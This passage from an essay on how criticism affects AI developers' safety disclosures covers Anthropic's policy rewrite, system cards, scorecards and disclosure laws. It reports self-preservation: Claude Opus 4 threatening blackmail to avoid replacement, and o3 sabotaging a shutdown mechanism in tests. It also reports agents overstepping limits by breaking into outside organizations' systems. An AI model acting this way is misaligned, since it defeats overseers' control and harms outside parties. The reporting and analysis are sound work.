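| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Public roadmap, with Anthropic grading its own progress |

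Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't help much, because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the protections its most capable models would need. It cited the research organization RAND, which considers its own highest standard for preventing model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic didn't list criticism as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to do so.

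GovAI reports another reason, more directly related to disclosure. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Critics who insisted on the pledge would have strengthened this incentive, even though they wanted more safety. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, so the incentive may not have changed its decisions.

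Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He agreed that the old policy had easily given the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said in more than a dozen conversations that it was. thezvi saw the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. A defender answered that the old approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead because this now looked very unlikely.

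Unlike greenhushing, this retreat was public. Anthropic gave up a commitment openly and explained why, much as some companies have openly replaced a climate target. The policy became less demanding, but Anthropic now had to publish more about its risks. The fear of looking hypocritical may still have played a part. Anthropic describes its new safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so it can miss one without breaking a promise. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the risk reports.

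Anthropic's later revisions to its policy gave outsiders a larger role. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second under the new policy, has more than 60 pages on whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. Those pages cover a model Anthropic hadn't released and the limitations of the report's argument, and they include a review of that argument by Claude, Anthropic's model.

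Anthropic's disclosures gave journalists material for hostile headlines, including The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article reports that people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise one of the risk ratings. Anthropic published the report with the criticisms from Claude's review included. It accepted them as fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

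In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed that section for METR, working from Anthropic's internal version. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes their review as questioning the methodology while agreeing that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led them to make minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. But outsiders might never learn of a review that a developer had blocked, so the published reviews could give too favourable a picture. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

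Anthropic has therefore published more since its policy was criticized, although its promises are weaker. The next risk report after August's will be a better test, because it will be the first that Anthropic writes after seeing the headlines about its filters. If it describes any new lapses in as much detail, the headlines probably didn't make Anthropic disclose less.

### The blackmail headlines

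In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in an invented company with access to its emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if it was shut down. Anthropic had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone to prevent it.

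In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) describes headlines saying that an Anthropic model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Many complaints on social media were about a different test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical behaviour. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Others weren't reassured by the protections Anthropic released it with, which were stricter than those for any of its earlier models.

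Goldman calls the headlines "fear-mongering" but praises Anthropic for its openness. *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It reports that the company told investors President Trump had at times objected to its warnings.

Anthropic could answer most of these complaints by changing how the model behaves or strengthening its protections, without publishing less. Only people who object to hearing about such tests at all give it a reason to publish less.

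Goldman predicted that other companies would probably be less open about their models' behaviour to avoid a backlash like the one over Claude Opus 4. Her examples of companies holding back don't support the prediction, because they happened before that backlash. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card in March 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1 in April.

Within days of OpenAI launching its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website explaining how it tests its models, the outside group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in Palisade's tests. A developer that leaves such a finding out of its system card can't count on it staying secret, since anyone with access to a released model can test the model.

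Anthropic continued to report unflattering findings. It stated its doubts about the threshold for automating AI research in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Critics can fairly complain that this weakened the policy, but Anthropic had reported its doubts before making the change.

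Anthropic mentioned blackmail again in the October 2026 filing, 17 months after the headlines. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quotes the company's statement that some models had engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". Anthropic warned that even isolated incidents could lead to public concern, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, whether or not they caused any harm. The company therefore mentioned the subject even though it expected such findings to hurt it.

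The filing is weaker evidence of openness than a system card, because a company selling shares can face legal trouble for hiding a serious risk. Nobody seems to have checked whether each of Anthropic's later system cards reported repeating the blackmail test and described it as fully as before.

Anthropic also had a reason to keep disclosing. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4, one of its product managers told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to pressure other developers to improve. If Anthropic believes this, it would expect each finding it leaves out to reduce that pressure.

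### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, without publishing any information about safety testing. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini explained this by telling TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the system card was still missing and that critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

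Google then published a six-page card. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, who called the information about safety tests "meager" and the delay worrying. Google denied breaking its commitments and said it would publish a fuller technical report when the final version of the model was ready. According to Fortune (2025), a longer report appeared in late June.

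In an open letter organized by PauseAI in August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. They asked it to define when a model counts as deployed and to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But the company gave the institute access only after releasing the model to the public.

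Google was criticized for publishing no model card, then for publishing a thin one, and again five months after the release for publishing so late. Google disclosed more each time it published, but not all of this can be attributed to the criticism. It had already promised the technical report in April, and it might have published it in June even if nobody had complained. The case is evidence against the idea that a developer avoids criticism by publishing nothing, at least when the model is prominent and other developers normally publish a card.

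Criticizing a developer for not disclosing doesn't always work. OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", and it kept to that decision after critics objected. Its newer systems o3 and o4-mini performed better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument has some merit. If a developer has already tested a stronger model for dangerous abilities and published the results, testing a weaker one will probably reveal less. But the weaker model could have weaker protections, and readers can't check that without a safety report.

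Google classed its model as experimental, so it could claim that it didn't have to publish a system card yet. OpenAI said that its model wasn't at the frontier, so it could claim that it didn't have to publish one at all. Neither company mentioned fear of criticism. Their reasons might have been excuses for a rushed launch, and Google was advertising its model at the time as the best on common benchmarks. A developer can disclose less by narrowing its definition of a release, which may be why the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment.

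Meta's card for Llama 4, published around the same time, was about as short as Google's six-page card and also drew complaints from safety researchers. Because several developers were publishing little at once, each had less reason to fear its short card would stand out.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got into other organizations' computer systems while the agents' developers were testing them. The developers had to decide what to say about events that had affected people outside their companies.

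Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 700 agents had taken part.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had got into outside systems and that one had read a person's private information. Google confirmed a case of its own only after a press report.

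OpenAI has attracted the most official attention. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. TRT Haber, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that California and 15 other states have opened a safety investigation into OpenAI, though it isn't clear which events prompted it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. None of these inquiries focuses on Google's case.

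The Google and OpenAI cases are too different to show that Google chose the safer course. Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. An incident with hundreds of agents and a well-known victim would probably have led to an inquiry however OpenAI had handled it. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the disclosure can't have caused the investigation.

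OpenAI kept reporting incidents after Hawley's inquiry began. In late September it disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused the training of its latest models. Anthropic also kept adding to its account, but it was less forthcoming about the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, rather than evidence that its models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. Anthropic had reported the incidents but chosen the interpretation that suited it best, which is closer to selective disclosure than to silence.

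*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by late November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. The suits are too recent to have had much effect on what developers publish, but they could make developers more cautious in 2027 even if critics became friendlier.

How developers disclose incidents is also weak evidence of how they will disclose ordinary test results. When an agent enters somebody else's system, the victim may find out and tell the press, so a developer that says nothing risks being accused of concealment as well as of the break-in. Bad behavior in a private test has no victim, and perhaps only a few employees know about it. A developer might therefore fully disclose every break-in and still leave an embarrassing test out of its next system card.

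### Other reasons to say less

Competition is one reason Anthropic gave for withholding information from Stanford's transparency index. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company treats the names of the five largest public datasets it trained its model on as proprietary, and it scored zero on that item. It received the point for the next item, on how it collects data from websites, because the researchers found an answer in the Claude 4 system card. A competitor could use a list of datasets to improve its own model, but would learn much less from a table of how often a model gave dangerous answers. Competition is therefore a good explanation for missing information about how a model was made, but a weaker one for missing safety results.

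Competition can also delay disclosure, because a developer that believes it has a few weeks' lead may release a model before its system card is ready. Competition would explain Google's conduct with Gemini 2.5 Pro at least as well as fear of critics does, since Google published a card within weeks and a longer report within about three months.

Developers may also disclose less for security reasons, which outsiders find hard to check. Anthropic says it may redact parts of its risk reports for public safety, legal compliance, privacy or the protection of intellectual property, but a reader who sees a redacted passage can't tell which of these applies. Version 3.0 requires an outside reviewer to judge whether redactions materially change a report's conclusions, but only if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted" and the model is "highly capable". "Highly capable" means that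 the model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, which GovAI notes is a very high bar.

Careful testing is slow and expensive. Anthropic halved the required frequency of its tests in 2024 because it thought rushed tests were worse. According to The Next Web, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had not been through all of the company's pre-release tests. A developer under this kind of pressure may publish fewer results because it ran fewer tests, and an outsider could mistake this for concealment unless the developer states which tests it skipped.

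The risk of lawsuits can push a developer to disclose less or more. If a developer reports a danger in a system card and someone is later harmed, a plaintiff can use the card to show that the developer knew about the danger. But a company selling shares can be sued if it fails to warn investors of risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerned risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

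A longer risk disclosure isn't necessarily more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Lawyers have good reason to prefer listing many things that could go wrong to estimating how likely each one is. If fear of lawsuits spread to system cards, they might become longer but less informative, with more general warnings and fewer test results.

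There is also little sign that public criticism has cost Anthropic much money. On November 18, 2026, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticizing the company's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, led the statement. The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a public share sale. Investors might have paid even more without the statement, but a company that can raise that much a day after such public criticism has no obvious financial reason to stop publishing system cards.

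Anthropic may have more to lose from cutting its disclosures. According to TRT Haber, it warned in its filing that departing from its safety commitments could cause a crisis with its employees and the public. When Calvin asked what the company really stood for, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed costly decisions it had made for safety, including its extensive reports and system cards. If Anthropic reduced them, Amodei could no longer use them to answer critics like Calvin.

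## How to criticize a safety document without rewarding silence

Anthropic kept publishing detailed reports through hostile coverage, but a developer with less invested in a reputation for openness might not. Some researchers who study corporate responsibility therefore think critics should hold back, at least at first. Others think safety documents would be worth little if critics held back.

### The case for restraint

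In a 2018 article about their study of award winners, Carlos and Lewis warned campaigners and policymakers that by monitoring companies they could "stifle the very practices they intend to encourage". They again worried that silence stops good practices from spreading. They give the example of IKEA, which for years has bought lumber from forests certified by the Forest Stewardship Council. IKEA doesn't mention this on the box or in the catalogue, so competitors that haven't heard about it feel no pressure to do the same.

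McDonald's once turned its golden arches upside down to make a "W" for International Women's Day. Critics called this hypocritical because McDonald's paid many working mothers badly and lobbied against higher minimum wages. This case is a weaker argument for restraint in criticism, since nobody loses much if McDonald's doesn't repeat the gesture. Silence does more harm when it hides something others could copy, such as IKEA's lumber policy or an AI developer's method for finding gaps in its filters.

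Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn go further and suggest tolerating some greenwashing at first. HEC Lausanne's *Left in the dark* (2016) summarizes their mathematical model, in which a company can ignore a responsible practice, adopt it superficially or adopt it in earnest. The model compares letting outsiders see the difference between superficial and earnest adoption from the start with letting them see it only later. Starting with little visibility works best when few companies would go straight from ignoring the practice to adopting it in earnest and companies that have adopted it rarely back out.

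Delaying outside checks can lead more companies to adopt a practice in earnest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 companies ignore a practice. While outsiders can't check, 40% of the companies still ignoring it adopt it superficially each year. Once outsiders can check, no more companies adopt it superficially. Each year from then on, 5% of the companies ignoring it adopt it in earnest, as do 40% of those that had adopted it superficially. After four years, about 19 companies have adopted it in earnest if outsiders could check from the start, and about 44 if outsiders could check only after the first two years.

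The result reverses if companies can easily back out. Suppose that, once the checks begin, half of the superficial adopters drop the practice each year and only 5% improve. Delaying the checks then produces about 10 earnest adopters, compared with 19 from checking at once.

Leading AI developers don't seem to meet the condition about backing out, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier commitments. The model also supports leniency only in the early stages. At least twelve developers have published scaling policies, so those stages are probably over for them. The argument for leniency works better for a first document from a newcomer, such as Mistral, which promised a scaling policy in 2024 but had not published one by July 2026.

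Hardly anyone seems to have argued both that criticism makes AI developers disclose less and that critics should therefore stop examining what they publish. Goldman came close when she predicted that the backlash over Claude Opus 4 would make other companies less open, but she didn't ask critics to stop.

### The case against restraint

A developer writes its own safety documents, chooses most of the tests and benefits from looking careful. If nobody checks the documents, they can turn into advertising. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated developers' scaling policies for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and warned that a developer may make strong commitments mainly for its reputation. One of their examples is xAI, whose draft policy set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded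 the thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI's final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out, which a reader would notice only by comparing it with the draft.

The legal scholar Fairfax (2025) argues in *For Corporate Hypocrisy* that exposing a company's hypocrisy prompts other people to look for the truth, pushes the company to explain itself or change, and shows that the broken promise mattered. AT&T, for example, spoke up for voting rights while giving more money than any other company to state politicians who sponsored restrictive voting laws. After critics pointed this out, AT&T acknowledged that it might support officials without agreeing with all their positions. Starbucks dropped a ban on staff wearing Black Lives Matter clothing after critics contrasted the ban with the company's public support for the movement.

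Starbucks changed a policy, but AT&T only admitted that its politics were complicated, which is a much smaller gain. Fairfax's examples also can't show how many companies responded to similar criticism by staying silent the next time. She knows that this happens and considers silence worse than hypocrisy, because critics can at least expose a company that doesn't live up to its claims.

Fairfax also reports that people judge a hypocritical company more harshly than one that behaves badly without having claimed otherwise, and judge companies more harshly than individuals. The hypocrisy penalty that Jordan and colleagues found for individuals therefore probably applies to companies too, which strengthens the case for restraint. Fairfax thinks people should judge many hypocritical companies less harshly, because a company consists of many people doing different things and a contradiction may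 not mean that anyone set out to deceive. A critic can show that a system card contradicts a scaling policy much more easily than they can prove that the developer lied.

Leniency also benefits developers. Many critics know people who work for them, and can easily assume that a company is careful because its researchers are conscientious. Some people in the AI safety community argue that critics should give developers no credit for essays, vague statements of support or promises to do better, because these require almost no sacrifice. They would reserve credit for actions that do, such as supporting a law that limits the developer's own business or reporting an incident before outsiders discover it.

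This seems right about promises that carry little risk for a company, but publishing a detailed risk report can hurt the company. Anthropic's report on its filters gave journalists a damaging story that they might never have found otherwise. Even advocates of harsher criticism accept that pressure could reduce transparency if it falls mostly on the most transparent companies. Critics can avoid this without going easier on anyone by putting more pressure on developers that publish little.

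### What to criticize, and whom

A critic can check a draft by asking what the developer could do to satisfy the criticism. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model gave useful help with a chemical weapon in 3% of attempts. If the headline is "Developer admits its AI helps terrorists", the developer can avoid a repeat by leaving the figure out of the next card. If the critic instead writes that the developer released the model without explaining why 3% was acceptable, the developer can respond by explaining its decision or improving its filters.

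The second version is at least as harsh, because it accuses the developer of a bad decision, while the first mostly complains about a bad sentence in a document. Critics are justified in objecting to publication if the document gives attackers useful details. They should then ask for a redaction and say which other results the developer should keep in the document.

Critics can also name silent developers in the same piece. Someone who finds a flaw in one developer's chemical weapons test could add which competitors have released comparable models without publishing any such test. In the payoff example, raising the chance that silence is criticized was enough to make silence no longer the best choice. Readers who hear about only one developer's flaws may also wrongly conclude that it is the worst.

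A critic who points out that a competitor hasn't published the same test has to check that the competitor's model is similar enough for the omission to matter, and that the result isn't in an earlier model card or a separate report. The comparison can also sound like an excuse for the developer that published, so it works better after the criticism than in place of it.

### When to publish, and what to ask for

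Critics can avoid mistakes by asking a developer for comment before publishing. Stanford's transparency index, for instance, lets companies contest their draft scores. A developer may also fix a problem before the criticism appears. But an early warning gives the developer time to prepare a flattering announcement, and a critic who depends on its answers may become reluctant to annoy it.

A fixed deadline solves most of this. The critic could send the developer the factual claims, but not the conclusions, and publish after a week whether or not it replies. If a flaw puts people at immediate risk and publicity would help them protect themselves, the critic should publish at once. If publicity would mainly help attackers, the critic should warn the developer privately first. A critic who has seen internal documents should also say what the developer could veto, as Jurkovic and colleagues did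 in their review for METR.

If the developer disclosed a failure itself, the critic should say so. An admission may soften the blame, as with Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrites, but only if readers know about it. Critics also have to look for failures that nobody admits, or they will repeat the pattern in the climate data, where only companies that had admitted missing a target got bad press.

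Critics can credit a developer with disclosing a failure without praising the developer. "Anthropic reported that it had left the gap open for eleven months" shows how the failure came to light and still holds Anthropic responsible for it. A developer that discloses a failure before anyone else finds it deserves more credit than one that confirms a journalist's story. It deserves less credit if the same failure appears in its next report, since otherwise developers could admit problems instead of fixing them.

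The last choice is between general disapproval and a request for a specific correction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) contains both kinds of criticism. It asks OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and anyone who reads the next version of OpenAI's policy can check whether it has. It also asks Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection, which Anthropic could claim to have done already.

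For at least one item of its transparency index, on the web crawlers that collect training data, Stanford CRFM gives sample sentences that would earn the point. Stelling and colleagues suggested an improvement for each of their 780 scores. They also calculated that a developer that matched the best score any competitor had achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall (51% elsewhere in the paper), three times the median of 18%. It helps to point to a competitor's document when requesting a change, because the developer can't easily call the request impossible.

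Fairfax points out that outsiders can check specific promises much more easily than vague ones, so specific criticism gives developers that want to avoid it a reason to be vague. Critics can offset this by marking vagueness down, as Stelling and colleagues do when they score "we may consider" below "we will". They are also more lenient on some criteria when a policy provides for outside audits, because an auditor can check what the developer does even if its public promise is vague.

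### How a scorecard should treat blanks

A scorecard compares developers automatically, so it can put pressure on silent ones without anyone writing an article about them. Whether it does depends on how it scores missing information. Suppose a scorecard has 10 items. Developer A reports on all 10 and passes 6, while developer B reports on only 3 and passes all of them. If the scorecard leaves out missing items, B scores 100% and A scores 60%, but if it counts them as failures, B scores 30% and A still scores 60%.

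| Scoring rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the reported items | 60% | 100% |
| Count blanks as failures | 60% | 30% |
| Count blanks as failures, but give half a point for a reported failure | 80% | 30% |

Suppose B would pass 4 of its 7 unreported items and fail the other 3. Publishing everything would cut B's score from 100% to 70% on a scorecard that counts only reported items, but raise it from 30% to 70% on one that counts blanks as failures. A sceptical buyer in Grossman's model treats a blank label the same way.

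If blanks count as failures, B still has no reason to publish the 3 items it would fail, because a reported failure and a blank both score zero. Giving half a point for a reported failure would fix that, and B would score 85% for publishing everything. But a developer that reported failing all 10 items would then score 50%, more than B gets for publishing 3 passes and hiding the rest. That ranking would be absurd in a measure of safety, though reasonable in a measure of openness.

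The simplest solution is to publish separate scores for openness and safety. A scores 100% on openness and B scores 30%. On safety, A passes 60% of the items and B passes somewhere between 30% and 100%, a range outsiders can't narrow until B publishes more. Journalists will prefer a single number, so the scorecard's makers should decide in advance which score to put in the headline.

A developer can have a good reason to leave a scorecard item blank, such as a test that doesn't apply to its model or a result that would help an attacker. The scorecard can mark these items separately if the developer explains them, but it should still show how many such items each developer has.

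### What the two main ratings do

Stelling and colleagues scored each scaling policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, and gave 0% for any criterion the policy didn't mention. They ignored system cards because developers vary greatly in how much they publish, and counting them could have favoured larger companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

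The study's table of scores leaves out developers that had no policy. The six Seoul signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), appear only in a footnote. Someone who sees only the table would think Cohere was the worst company, although Cohere did publish a policy. The omission makes sense in a study of what policies contain, but adding the six at 0% would be fairer when the scores are used to compare companies.

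The scores would also be too low for a developer with strong protections and a sparse policy, and too high for one that breaks detailed promises. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy that came third, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. They assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

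The Future of Life Institute rates companies more broadly and includes those that publish little. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas. In early December 2026, its home page still listed the July edition as the latest. The table compares the institute's grades with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Answered the institute's survey | SaferAI score |
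|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | None |
| xAI | F | D | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | None |
| Mistral | F | F | No | None |

The institute has no fixed rule for scoring blanks. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Companies that said little generally scored badly. The five that answered the survey are the top five overall, though more careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. But Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4, so the answers alone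 can't have made much difference.

The grades for safety frameworks may be fair as judgements of safety, but they give a developer little reason to publish a weak policy. The experts gave xAI a D for a policy that the institute considers to have large gaps, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, only one step lower, though they had no policy. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulations they operate under.

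The institute also chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It left out spending on protecting models from theft, for instance, because companies rarely disclose it. This is practical, but if every developer stopped publishing something, an index built this way might drop the question instead of marking everyone down. Keeping the item and leaving the entries blank would show readers that no company had disclosed the information.

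Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) shows how such an index can affect coverage. The headline is about leading developers weakening their commitments, and a developer that never made any could not be criticized for that. But the article also reports the failing grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Without the index, a reporter would have had little reason to mention Mistral in a story about safety pledges.

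### Signs that criticism is backfiring

The clearest warning sign that criticism is making a developer disclose less is that its next document omits the results critics attacked and keeps the others. Weaker signs are vaguer wording in the criticized passages, newly redacted details, and a refusal to answer questions it used to answer. For example, xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's previous survey but not the 2026 one. The institute gives no reason. The company might have been annoyed by its D grade in the previous edition, short of staff, or uninterested.

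Critics who want to know how their criticism affects disclosure could list every result in each safety document and note which ones drew public criticism. When the next document appears, they would mark each result as kept, corrected, made vaguer or removed. They should decide how to classify changes before the new document comes out, so that they aren't tempted to count every change as a success.

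Suppose critics attacked 8 of the 48 results in a system card, and the next card omits 4 of those 8 and 4 of the other 40. The developer has dropped half of the criticized results but only a tenth of the rest. If it had dropped 8 results at random, the chance of dropping at least 4 criticized ones would be about 1 in 50. If the next card instead omits 1 of the 8 and 4 of the 40, there is no sign that the criticism backfired.

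Even a lopsided comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because critics tend to attack the most alarming results, which developers also have the best security reasons to withhold. The comparison is more convincing if competitors keep publishing the same kind of result, or if the developer gives no reason for removing it. Critics could also ask current or former employees who worked on the document why a result was removed, and keep their names confidential.

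The record should also include developers that nobody criticized. If one developer gets bad headlines for a test and three competitors then leave the same test out of their next cards, the criticism may have backfired even if the first developer keeps reporting it. Criticism may also lead competitors to disclose more, as happened with the shareholder resolutions that Reid and Toffel studied. Critics who follow only the developer they criticized would miss both effects.

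## What changes when the law requires disclosure

Critics can punish an AI developer for staying silent only if they notice the silence and other people care about it. A legislature can fine a developer that publishes nothing, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that allow such fines. Lyon and Maxwell recognized this advantage of legal penalties in 2005 but doubted that large enough penalties would be politically acceptable.

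### What developers must publish

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish and comply with a scaling policy, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The policy must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, use of outside testers and protections against theft. If the developer changes the policy materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

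A large developer must also publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it releases a new model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A system card with this information counts as a transparency report. Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

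New York has a similar law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, moved it closer to California's. But New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their policies "in detail", which California's law doesn't. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on what developers must report or publish.

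The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complies with the disclosure rules, including its own scaling policy. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, neither California nor New York requires such audits.

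The EU AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, and gives them extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a scaling policy and a risk report on each model. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

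| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; scaling policies and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

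In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so campaigners can't bring cases themselves. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and says the bill is much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed. Small penalties at least seem politically acceptable. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0.

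### What only officials see

Some of the most useful information never reaches the public. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those models include the unreleased ones that METR worried about. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

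In Europe the public may see even less. Signatories of the code send full documents to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have given officials a scaling policy that its critics have never seen.

The argument that developers should stay silent because disclosure draws criticism doesn't apply to private reports, since critics can't attack a document they haven't read. A developer can admit more to an official than it would to a journalist. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in a private report, and competitors can't learn from it.

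### Late, thin and vague documents

Under the duty to publish, a criticized developer can no longer legally respond by publishing nothing, though it can still publish less. The duty also weakens the claim that publishing draws more criticism than silence, because a missing document is now a breach of the law and easy to criticize.

| Duty in SB 53 | What it prevents | What a developer can still do |
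|---|---|---|
| Publish a scaling policy | Having no policy | Make promises too vague to break |
| Report on a new model by release day | A missing or late system card | Summarize the results in a few lines |
| Justify policy changes within 30 days | Dropping a promise unannounced | Weaken the promise and explain why |
| Explain redactions | Unmarked cuts | Give a general reason, such as trade secrets |
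| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The worst selective disclosure | Leave out findings on other subjects |

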